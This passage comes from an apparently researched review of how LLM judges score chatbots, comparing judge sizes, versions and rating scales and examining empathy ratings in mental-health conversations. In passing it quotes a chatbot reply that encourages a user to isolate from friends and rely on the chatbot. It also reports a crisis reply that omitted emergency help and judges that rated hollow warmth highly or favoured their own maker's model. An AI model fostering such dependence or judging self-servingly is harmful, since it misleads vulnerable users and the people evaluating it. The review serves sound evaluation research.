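| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

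The larger sibling always matched human preferences slightly better. On correctness, the gap was large for GPT-5.4 and noticeable for Claude, but small for the other three pairs. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than GPT-4o's, a difference well within sampling error for 350 items.

Between GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4, kappa also rose by less than 0.01 on MT-Bench, but it doubled on JudgeBench. An evaluator who tests a cheaper judge only against human preferences could therefore miss that it is much worse than a more expensive one at recognising correct answers.

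Criterion scores show other differences. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, had judges score summaries and lists of action items from customer calls on a scale from 1 to 5. They used the larger model GPT-6.1 Sol as the reference, so their numbers show how judges differ from Sol and not how often they are wrong. The table gives each judge's average score minus Sol's:

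| Judge | Faithfulness | Completeness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.06 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.43 | −0.65 | −1.19 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | +0.85 | +0.65 | +0.23 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +1.03 | +0.95 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +0.54 | +0.63 | +0.02 |

Luna, a cheaper model from Sol's maker, reproduced Sol's averages almost exactly. Haiku was much stricter, and the Qwen judges were more lenient, though the smallest Qwen model was less so than the two larger ones. Small judges therefore aren't all strict or all lenient.

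A large judge sometimes agrees more with another company's model than with its own smaller sibling. When Laskar and colleagues had judges choose between two summaries, Haiku 5.5 had a kappa of only 0.16 with its larger sibling, Claude Sonnet 5.5, while OpenAI's Luna reached 0.44 with Sonnet. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), a paper on automated peer review, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Pro gave the same verdict on 88% of comparisons, and each agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 77% to 79%.

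### The Qwen3 and MiniMax study

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared two ways of upgrading a judge. They used four Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 billion (1.7B), 4B, 14B and 32B parameters, to study the move to a larger model from the same family, and MiniMax M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7 to study the move to a newer release. Some tests also included two models from other makers, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, as reference points.

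The judges worked on four datasets. Three consist of pairwise comparisons: LLMBar, PandaLM (which covers a broad range of requests) and a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. The fourth, Judge's Verdict, has answers to technical questions that people rated on three levels. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen judges matched the human label, along with the best judge on each dataset:

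| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A judge with nearly nineteen times as many parameters as its smaller sibling was clearly better on LLMBar and moderately better on Arena votes. It scored slightly lower on the other two datasets, but those differences could be due to chance.

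Yang and colleagues then tested each upgrade from one judge to the next, using only items for which both judges had given readable verdicts. They used McNemar's test, which is based on the items that exactly one of the two judges got right. If the judges are equally good, each should be right on about half of those items. The researchers ran 18 tests. If the tests were independent and no upgrade made any difference, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. They therefore applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests.

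After the correction, only the upgrade from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B was significant, both on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%, and on Arena votes. None of the nine tests between successive MiniMax releases was significant even before the correction, and accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

Judge size may still matter above 4B. On LLMBar, accuracy rose by another 6 points between 4B and 32B, and two small improvements can add up to a real one even if neither is significant alone. The study compared only neighbouring sizes, so its results don't show whether the 32B judge is better than the 4B judge.

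The more accurate judges were also less biased on LLMBar. Swapping the order of the responses changed 32% of verdicts for Qwen3 1.7B and 12% to 15% for the MiniMax judges. Length bias, measured by adding a harmless but uninformative passage to a response, was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. Across the eight judges, accuracy correlated at −0.96 with the rate of changed verdicts. But eight judges from two makers can't show that ability itself reduces bias, since the makers' training may differ in other ways. Even MiniMax M2.7, the best judge on PandaLM, changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the order changed.

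### Small judges with repeatable scores

A small judge can give very stable scores that bear little relation to human ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two judges that run on local hardware, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A version of GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions on facts, instructions, maths, reasoning and writing. Each judge scored every response from 0 to 100 three times with the same instructions, and nine people scored each response independently.

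| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average distance from human score | 27.7 | 18.6 |

Both judges were too lenient, but leniency can't explain the low correlations because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Response length explains almost none of the disagreement. The human scores were unusually consistent, with an average correlation of 0.967 between two raters, so the responses differed in ways that people could recognise. The two judges had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either had with the human raters, so an evaluator who compared only the two judges would have overestimated their quality.

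Correlation with human scores varied by subject. LLaMA's was 0.592 on factual questions but only 0.026 on maths, where Qwen's was 0.506. Tiwari showed that repeatability is a poor measure of quality but did not test larger siblings, so the study does not show how much a larger model would help.

Both judges date from 2024, and newer local models may do better. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used five judges to score a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, the local models Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B agreed with two commercial judges about as well as those two agreed with each other. No dental expert had graded the responses, so the study can't rule out that all the judges share the same mistakes. It also found no significant difference, which is weaker than showing that the judges are equivalent.

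### Why a larger judge may give different results

One explanation is that a judge must be able to solve the problem the chatbots were given. A tenant's request may require knowing a legal deadline, and a judge that doesn't know it may give Birch full marks for accuracy. The large gap between GPT-5.4 and its mini version on JudgeBench fits this explanation, but giving a small judge the knowledge it lacks is a more direct test.

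In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) added a good reference answer to the prompts of three Qwen3 judges (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B) and tested them on RewardBench, where one response in each pair is labelled as better. The reference answer raised the 4B judge's accuracy from 77% to 86% on reasoning tasks and from 60% to 70% on difficult chat comparisons. The 0.6B judge hardly changed and stayed close to chance. Missing knowledge therefore explains part of the 4B judge's errors, but a very small model may not be able to use a reference answer.

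Clear criteria can reduce the advantage of a larger judge too. In *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote detailed criteria for responses to professional questions, and judges only had to decide whether a response met each one. The cheaper o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-4.1 did, with kappas of 0.603 and 0.605, and about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.589). Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower kappa of 0.535. However, o4-mini is a reasoning model, so its lower price doesn't mean it was the weaker of the two OpenAI judges.

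A second explanation is that small judges give more weight to presentation and less to correctness. The smallest Qwen judge's weak result on LLMBar and its strong reaction to padding support this. But larger judges can be more biased than their smaller siblings in other ways. In *Reliability without Validity*, GPT-5.4 had a net position bias of 0.083, compared with 0.013 for GPT-5.4-mini. The correlation between response length and verdict was close to zero for all 21 judges. This doesn't contradict the padding test, because the correlation was measured on ordinary MT-Bench responses, whose extra length may contain useful information.

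Small judges might also avoid the low end of the scale. This would explain the high scores from LLaMA-3-8B and the Qwen judges, but not the low scores from Haiku 5.5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the opposite pattern in five judges. Human raters put about 25% of their ratings for traits such as grammar and syntax in the top two levels, but no judge put more than 9.3% of its scores for any trait there. The judges also used the lowest level far more often than people did. The part of the scale a judge favors therefore seems to depend more on the particular model than on its size.

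The rating scale can also change how a small judge compares with others. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three of ten judges at rating sentiment on seven-point scales, but came eighth to tenth on a scale from 0 to 100. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 17 judges in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* and found that larger and stronger ones were generally better at separating good responses from bad ones and less sensitive to the choice of scale.

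Difficulty with the output format explains little of the difference between current judges. In the customer-call study, the judges had to return their scores in a fixed structure. Qwen3.5 2B had the lowest success rate, producing valid scores for 95.6% of responses. Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters reached 100%, higher than the 98.3% of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

A judge can give a valid but wrong score when the scale is unusual. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge and converted all scores to a range of 0 to 100. Replacing a standard scale with one from 6 to 7 changed 16% of scores by more than 10 points, while a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 changed 81.5% by that much. A likely reason is that the judge gives an excellent response a round 7, which converts to 100 on the first scale but only 80 on the second.

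How a study handles unreadable outputs can also create an apparent difference between judges. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and the accuracy of some pairs rose by up to 32 percentage points. But their software counted every unreadable first verdict as a vote for response A and kept no record of how often this happened. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from judges later giving readable verdicts.

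### Size and reasoning settings

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can turn this off to save time. For small judges, this setting can matter as much as size. The table shows the accuracy that Jayarao and colleagues measured on two parts of RewardBench:

| Qwen3 judge | Difficult chat, reasoning off | Difficult chat, on | Reasoning tasks, off | Reasoning tasks, on |
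|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 45% | 47% | 52% | 70% |
| 1.7B | 47% | 60% | 66% | 87% |
| 4B | 60% | 79% | 77% | 96% |

On difficult chat, the 1.7B judge with reasoning matched the 4B judge without it, and on reasoning tasks it scored 10 points higher. Reasoning also made the 4B judge less sensitive to position and padding, but required about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. On safety questions, a detailed rubric helped more than reasoning, because a judge can't work out a company's refusal policy by reasoning longer about the response. The rubric raised the 4B judge's accuracy from 84% to 95%, while reasoning raised it only to 88%.

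Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reasoning effort made almost no difference, but they gave their judges the correct answer in the prompt and never tested them without reasoning.

The reasoning setting also matters for comparisons between siblings. *Reliability without Validity* turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, so the gap between them might differ in normal use. GPT-6 Luna agreed poorly with Arena voters when it ran without reasoning, yet in the customer-call study it was among the judges closest to both large reference models. The reasoning setting may partly explain this contrast, but the tasks also differed, and the customer-call result measures agreement with large models rather than with users.

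### New versions and retired judges

A judge's scores can also change when its maker releases a new version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this with 12 judges on 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. The Portuguese essays followed the format of Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points, but an evaluator who looked only at their correlations with human scores would have missed this, because those were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

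Five pairs of judges were older and newer models from the same maker. In all five pairs, the average score differed between versions by more than chance could explain, in one case by 133 points. If a school had switched versions between two years, students' writing could have appeared to improve or decline sharply even if the essays were identical. Chatbot scores may shift by different amounts, but the same problem arises whenever an evaluator compares this year's chatbot scores with last year's after changing the judge's version.

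A new version of a judge can also agree more with a reference model on one task and less on another. In the customer-call study, agreement with GPT-6.1 Sol on choosing between summaries rose from 0.47 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.56 for GPT-6 Luna. On judging how an AI agent had handled a support conversation, it fell from 0.78 to 0.58.

Some model names always point to the latest version, so a judge can change without any change in the evaluator's code. To detect this, Sunkavalli sent the same 12 essays to every judge at several points during the study. The check showed that Claude Sonnet 4 had stopped responding because the platform had classed it as a legacy model. It had scored the Portuguese essays but not the English ones, and the missing scores could not be replaced. The model had been retired rather than silently changed, and the five shifts the study measured were between models with different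 names. The study therefore shows how large a version effect can be, but not how often providers change a model without renaming it.

Evaluators can also detect shifts in scores by re-scoring a small fixed set. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change would have needed about 100. If the new judge scores the fixed set 0.4 points higher than the old one, the evaluator can subtract 0.4 from the new judge's later scores. In Sunkavalli's test, calibrating this way with human-scored essays reduced the false decline from 133 points to 0.1, but disagreements about individual essays remained.

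Subtracting a constant corrects only leniency. To correct compression, the evaluator can fit a line that converts the new scores into the old ones, but this also magnifies the noise. Stretching the small judge's 0.2-point gap between the best and worst chatbots back to 1.1 points requires multiplying by 5.5, which raises the margin of error from 0.12 to about 0.65. Neither correction helps if the new judge applies a different standard, since it may then rank the chatbots differently on the fixed set too.

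For scores to stay comparable, a report needs to record the judge's exact version, the platform, the dates of the calls, the full prompt, the scale, the temperature and the reasoning setting. Yang and colleagues add the number of valid and readable items, the rules for ties and unreadable outputs, and the results of tests with swapped and padded responses. They also recommend keeping the raw outputs so that others can check whether a change came from the judge or the parser. Keeping the candidates' responses is just as important, because a new judge can rescore them after the old one is retired. If the provider announces a retirement in advance, the evaluator can run both judges on the fixed set while the old one is still available.

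## Scores for single criteria such as empathy

An overall score combines several qualities, so two judges can agree on the total while disagreeing about every part of it. Suppose two judges score Birch's kind but partly wrong answer to the tenant, and the overall score is the average of accuracy and empathy:

| Judge | Accuracy | Empathy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Second judge | 5 | 3 | 4 |

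The judges' overall scores are identical, but their criterion scores show that the second judge failed to detect the incorrect deadline and rated the sympathetic opening lower than the first judge did. These differences matter when one quality counts more than the others, such as accuracy in legal advice or empathy in emotional support.

Empathy is especially hard to score because raters don't all mean the same thing by it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of chatbots for mental health and long-term illness.

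### What raters mean by empathy

Definitions of empathy usually mix four things. Warmth is a friendly, caring tone. Validation means telling users that their feelings make sense. Understanding means the reply accurately reflects what the user feels and why. Attunement means the reply suits this person at this moment, which can call for a question or a gentle objection instead of comfort.

Studies define empathy differently. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as warmth, validation and concern, and scores understanding separately. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general empathy, which is warm acknowledgement of the user's feelings, from emotion-specific empathy, which requires the reply to identify the exact emotion. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) defines empathy as attunement, and its instructions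 limit a reply that only performs warmth to 3 out of 5.

These definitions can lead to opposite scores. Suppose a user writes that they have cancelled on their friends three weekends in a row, and that the chatbot is the only one who understands them. The chatbot replies:

> I'm so glad you told me. Your feelings are completely valid, and you're stronger than you know. You don't owe anyone your time, and I'm always here for you.

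A judge that rewards warmth could give this reply a 5, since every sentence is kind. A clinician could give it a 1 because the praise would fit any user, and because the chatbot encourages this one to withdraw from their friends and rely on it without asking why they keep cancelling. The clinician might prefer a plainer reply that asks what goes through the user's mind just before they cancel, but the judge might give that reply only a 3. Training a chatbot on the judge's scores would then move it away from what the clinician wants.

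Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that empathy depends on context and can't be reduced to warmth, which many existing evaluators use as a substitute for it. One of their experiments shows that tone can strongly affect a judge's score. They trained three models on the same conversations, once with the original replies and once with replies rewritten in a warm tone. GPT-4o then judged how well the trained models answered counselling questions. The models trained on warm replies scored about 1.0 to 1.3 points higher, with a DeepSeek model getting 4.49 instead of 3.19. Some of this gain may be deserved, since warmth is often appropriate in counselling, but we can't tell how much without human ratings of the same replies.

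### Agreement among three judges

Keeman and Keeman tested whether judges agree on empathy and related criteria. They wrote 20 conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching, in which the user gradually puts more pressure on the chatbot, for example by hinting at a crisis or becoming dependent on it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went through each ten-turn conversation five times, producing 3,000 messages. Three judges (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored every message with the same prompt, temperature and parser.

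The judges scored six criteria from 0 to 5. They also answered a yes-or-no question about whether the user was in a crisis. The table shows how well the three judges agreed on the scored criteria, measured by Krippendorff's alpha and by the average ICC between two judges:

| Criterion | Alpha | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Tone consistency | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Crisis handling | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Advice safety | 0.47 | 0.34 |
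| Boundary safety (not encouraging dependence) | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Affective complexity (handling complex emotions) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Empathy | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Weighted overall score | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Crisis handling counts for 30% of the overall score and empathy for 20%. Agreement on the overall score is moderate (ICC 0.47), but it is much better on crises and boundaries, and much worse on empathy, tone and complex emotions.

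Empathy is clearly among the criteria on which these judges agree least, but whether it comes last depends on the statistic. It has the lowest alpha, which Keeman and Keeman treat as their main finding about the criteria. Its ICC is about the same as those of tone consistency and affective complexity.

Tone consistency has the highest alpha and the lowest ICC. Keeman and Keeman explain that all three judges gave almost every message a 4 or a 5 for tone, so their scores agreed but didn't separate better messages from worse ones. Such a narrow range would produce a low ICC. The high alpha is harder to explain, since alpha also corrects for chance and normally drops when scores barely vary. Part of the gap may come from the formulas, because this version of alpha uses only the order of the scores, while the ICC uses the size of the differences. An evaluator who saw only the alpha would trust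 the tone scores most, although they had almost no relation to a psychologist's scores.

The judges agreed most on whether there was a crisis at all (alpha = 0.80), and were unanimous on all but 204 of the 3,000 messages. They agreed less on how well the response handled the crisis, but still more than on most other criteria.

### Comparison with a psychologist

Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right. Keeman and Keeman therefore compared them with a psychologist who had scored 173 of the messages with the same instructions. Some criteria didn't apply to every message, so the numbers of scores differ. The table gives each judge's ICC with the psychologist, along with the ICC for the judges' average score:

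| Criterion | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary safety (about 109 messages) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Affective complexity (about 52) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Advice safety (about 24) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Crisis handling (about 11) | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Empathy | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
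| Tone consistency | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

Leniency explains little of the disagreement about empathy. On average, GPT-5.4 mini rated messages only 0.28 points higher than the psychologist did, but its ICC was 0.02, so its scores barely predicted which messages the psychologist would find empathetic. In the largest disagreements, the judges gave a 4 or 5 to warm but empty messages that the psychologist rated 1 or 2, even though their instructions capped such messages at 3.

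In the most serious case, a user was about to harm themselves. The chatbot's reply was warm, but it didn't direct the user to emergency help or involve a parent who was present. Gemini gave it 5 out of 5 for both empathy and crisis handling, while the psychologist gave it 0 for empathy. Judges can also be too strict. When another user swore in anger, the chatbot told them to call emergency services if they might hurt someone. Claude apparently took the outburst as a sign of possible violence and gave the reply a 2 for empathy, while the other two judges gave it a 5.

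On the crisis question, Cohen's kappa was 0.49 to 0.67 between the judges and the psychologist and 0.73 to 0.90 between pairs of judges, so agreement among the judges would have overstated their agreement with him. Claude flagged 15 messages that the psychologist did not, and missed two that he did. Extra flags are the safer error in a tool that refers conversations to a human. Keeman and Keeman consider the crisis flag ready for this use, but the psychologist flagged only about 12 of the 173 messages, which is too few to estimate how often a judge would miss a real crisis.

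The researchers suggest that judges give high scores to hollow warmth because their developers trained them on human approval, which favours warm and agreeable text. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. They also conclude that a better prompt would not solve the problem, although they used only one prompt.

One psychologist's scores are a weak reference for a criterion as subjective as empathy. This psychologist works for the authors' company, Keido Labs, and helped design the scoring instructions, so he knew exactly what they were meant to measure. But other clinicians might disagree with him, and without a second rater we can't tell how closely we should expect any judge to match his scores. He also acknowledged being lenient about medical advice. He gave a 5 to a message about reducing an antidepressant, while the judges gave it a 1 or 2, and the judges may have been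 right.

Keeman and Keeman also have an interest in the result, because they offer their own judge, aipsy-judge-1.0, as an alternative to the three they criticise. They trained it on a weighted mix of the three judges' scores, with weights chosen partly from the psychologist's ratings. Its ICC with this mix was 0.71 for empathy, up from 0.50 before training, but fell slightly for advice and boundaries. These figures measure its agreement with the mix, not with clinicians. Keeman and Keeman acknowledge that it beats each of the three judges by construction. It also can't correct an error that all three share. Even the strictest of them gave the reply in the self-harm case a 4 for empathy, so no weighting could lower the score to the psychologist's 0.

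### Judges that rarely give low scores

A judge that rarely uses the low end of the scale will miss most bad replies, even if its average score looks reasonable. Keeman and Keeman found that Qwen3 8B and 14B returned readable output but gave nearly every message a 4 or 5. Across all 3,000 messages, the 14B model gave a failing score on at least one criterion to 0.5%, compared with 14.9% for the average of the three larger judges. It caught only 1.8% of the failures the larger judges identified, and its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.01 with theirs. One chatbot message told the user to come and talk whenever they liked because they were never a burden. The larger judges gave it a 0 or 1 for boundaries, and Qwen gave it a 5.

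The comparison uses other judges as the reference, so it shows that Qwen's scores differed from theirs, but not that every failure Qwen missed was real. But because the rank correlation was near zero, rescaling Qwen's scores wouldn't make them agree with the other judges' scores.

Keeman and Keeman attribute the problem to the model family and its training rather than to model size, because the two Qwen models behaved almost identically. Two sizes are weak evidence for that, but the scores from Gemma 4 26B also support it. Gemma did give 1s and 2s, although it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token. On the messages that the psychologist had rated, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the larger judges' average.

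Larger judges can have a milder form of the same problem. Gemini marked 5.4% of messages as failing on boundaries, compared with 19.5% for Claude and 28.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. It was the most lenient judge overall, partly because it favoured replies from its own maker's model. A team that used Gemini to decide which messages needed human review would send far fewer than a team that used either of the other two.

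Gemini 2.5 Flash isn't lenient with every candidate. She and colleagues had it score Japanese dialogues in which a model supports a patient with a chronic illness. For each candidate, it judged 100 dialogues, and three crowd workers rated each of them. These are the average scores for general empathy on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Candidate | Gemini | Crowd workers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | undefined |
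| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp 13B, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Swallow 8B, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 |

Gemini scored the strong models higher than people did and the weak ones lower. Its scores for the best and worst models were 2.7 points apart, while the highest and lowest human averages were 0.9 apart. It also scored o3-pro clearly higher than the DeepSeek model, though the crowd workers rated the two almost equally.

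Gemini gave all 100 of o3-pro's dialogues a 5, so no correlation can be calculated, and a developer can't use the scores to find the model's weaker replies. The correlations for the other candidates are moderate to strong, but some may partly reflect obvious failures, because the study automatically gave the lowest score to any dialogue in the wrong format.

### Ranking chatbots by empathy

A judge that is unreliable on single replies can still rank chatbots well by their average empathy. The largest clinical comparison, by Badawi and colleagues, supports this. It used 1,000 mental-health conversations, each with one human reply and nine replies by language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria.

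The researchers averaged the scores for each source of replies, left out any that a judge had written itself, and calculated a consistency ICC and an absolute-agreement ICC for each judge. Leniency lowers only the second. The table gives the range across the four judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini). The last column shows the experts' lowest and highest average for the nine models:

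| Criterion | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge minus experts | Experts' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 3.07 to 4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 3.32 to 4.76 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 3.20 to 4.72 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 3.62 to 4.60 |
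| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 4.07 to 4.89 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 4.08 to 4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 4.46 to 4.96 |

For empathy, all four judges ordered the sources much as the experts did but gave them higher scores. The judges would therefore be more useful for ranking chatbots than for checking a minimum score. This agreement on order is less certain than it looks, because each intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is based on only nine averages. Claude's consistency ICC, for example, was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

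Badawi and colleagues suggest that judges did badly on safety because they lack the necessary expertise. The narrow range of scores may also explain the result, since the experts gave every model an average of at least 4.46 for safety. The criteria with the widest ranges generally have the highest consistency. A test set with more unsafe replies would better show whether judges can recognise them.

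The Keeman study's 0.18 came from comparing scores for single messages, so it is compatible with these high ICCs. The judges in the clinical study also made large errors on individual replies. Their mean squared error for empathy was 1.12 to 1.39. Subtracting the square of each judge's average leniency leaves about 0.72 to 0.82, a root-mean-square error of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

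Averaging can hide errors of this size. Suppose the chatbots' true empathy levels have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A judge's score for a single reply misses the chatbot's level by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.9, and so does an expert's. If the two errors are independent, the expected correlation between the judge's and the expert's averages across chatbots is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.9² / n),

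where n is the number of replies per chatbot. With one reply, the correlation is 0.10. With 100 replies, it is 0.92. The judge is no better at scoring a single reply in the second case, so a high correlation between averages doesn't justify using it to flag individual conversations.

Whole conversations give a judge more evidence than single replies. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) had three chatbots act as therapists for 20 simulated patients. Four psychologists and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the resulting 60 conversations on five criteria, each from 1 to 6, with written descriptions of the scores. None of the criteria is empathy alone. The closest is the therapeutic relationship, meaning how well the chatbot builds and maintains a collaborative relationship with the patient.

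On the average of all five criteria, the judge's ranking of the conversations had a Kendall's tau of 0.38 with the psychologists' average, which means the two rankings put about 69% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. When the researchers compared each of the four psychologists with the average of the other three, tau was 0.40, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.16, so only one did better than the judge. He and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline as fairer, although the judge had a small advantage because its reference averaged four raters instead of three. The judge's prompt also included five conversations with these psychologists' average scores, which may have helped it match them.

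Pombal and colleagues call the judge's correlation with the psychologists strong, but it is strong only compared with the psychologists' modest agreement with each other. This matters for the Keeman result too, because a second psychologist might have agreed poorly with the first about empathy. Unlike the Keeman study, MindEval excludes conversations with an imminent risk of self-harm, where one of the Keeman judges made its worst error.

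### Concrete and vague criteria

Judges usually match people better on criteria that refer to something visible in the text. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared judges' ratings with people's on five traits, not including empathy. The study mainly tested whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. As a measure of behaviour, 151 people rated 300 replies by 25 models, with about three ratings per reply. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same replies and 2,200 others, but no judge rated models from its own maker.

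For single replies, the correlation between people and judges ranged from 0.14 for deference, meaning that a model stays within the request and withholds its own judgment, to 0.60 for guardedness, meaning caution and refusal. The table gives ICCs for single replies in the first three columns and the correlation between the models' average scores in the last:

| Trait | Among people | Among judges | People and judges | Model averages |
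|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

A rater can point to a refusal or an unnecessary disclaimer, but whether a reply is deferential depends on what the rater thinks a good assistant should do. People disagreed about deference too, so the judges had no clear human standard to match. Averaging improved agreement on every trait, but agreement on deference was still the lowest. Contreras chose the 300 replies that people rated to cover a wide range of scores, so the figures that involve human ratings may be higher than they would be on ordinary replies. This choice did not affect the agreement among judges, which was measured on a larger set of 1,499 replies.

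Even when a criterion is concrete, a judge can also score a simpler feature in its place. The judges' verbosity scores correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. People apparently distinguished long answers from needlessly long ones, while the judges mostly went by length. A judge could similarly score empathy by the number of kind phrases.

The crisis question in the Keeman study fits the pattern, since it is about whether something is present, not how good it is. Agreement on boundary safety was also fairly good, perhaps because an invitation to rely on the chatbot is easy to find in the text.

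Anchored scales, which describe what each score means, should help for the same reason, but the evidence from these studies is mixed. MindEval used them and got good results by the psychologists' own standard. Keeman and Keeman also used them, but their judges broke an explicit rule about hollow warmth. EmplifAI's prompts described every score from 1 to 5, yet Gemini gave o3-pro a perfect average. A description may not help if it depends on a distinction the judge can't make, such as the one between hollow warmth and real empathy.

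Judges might assess empathy better by answering questions about observable features of a reply, such as whether it names the feeling the user expressed, refers to a detail of the user's situation, praises the user for something specific, or encourages them to rely on the chatbot. This approach worked well for the professional questions in PRBench, but none of the empathy studies here tested it. A reply could also pass all the checks and still feel mechanical.

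### Who rates the empathy

Clinicians and lay people can both disagree with a judge about empathy, but for different reasons. The psychologist in the Keeman study marked replies down for validating too much, while the crowd workers in She and colleagues' study wanted more validation. The researchers found that where Gemini and the crowd workers disagreed most, o3-pro's replies were polite, accurate and full of constructive advice. Gemini rated them flawless, but the crowd workers marked them down for moving on to solutions without acknowledging the patient's distress. In one reply, o3-pro pointed out the patient's mistake and said it wasn't too late to correct it.

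The crowd workers and the psychologist both objected to replies that didn't respond to the person's actual state, but adding more comfort could raise the crowd workers' scores and lower the psychologist's. The evaluator therefore has to decide whose standard the criterion represents before choosing a judge that matches it.

People who use a chatbot may rate it differently from other judges. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a GPT-4o coach that encouraged people to exercise. The first had instructions not to be empathetic, the second used the model's ordinary empathy, and the third also followed response strategies taken from healthcare professionals. Over six weeks, each participant used all three versions in turn, without knowing which was which.

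The 13 participants in the analysis barely distinguished the three versions, giving them average weekly ratings for "empathetic" of 4.62, 4.79 and 4.96, with margins of error between 0.7 and 0.9. Some rated the version without empathy as the most empathetic. The researchers considered the difference obvious, and scores from a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge matched their view. Across 237 conversations, the first version scored significantly lower than the other two on all three of the judge's measures of empathy, but the other two did not differ significantly from each other.

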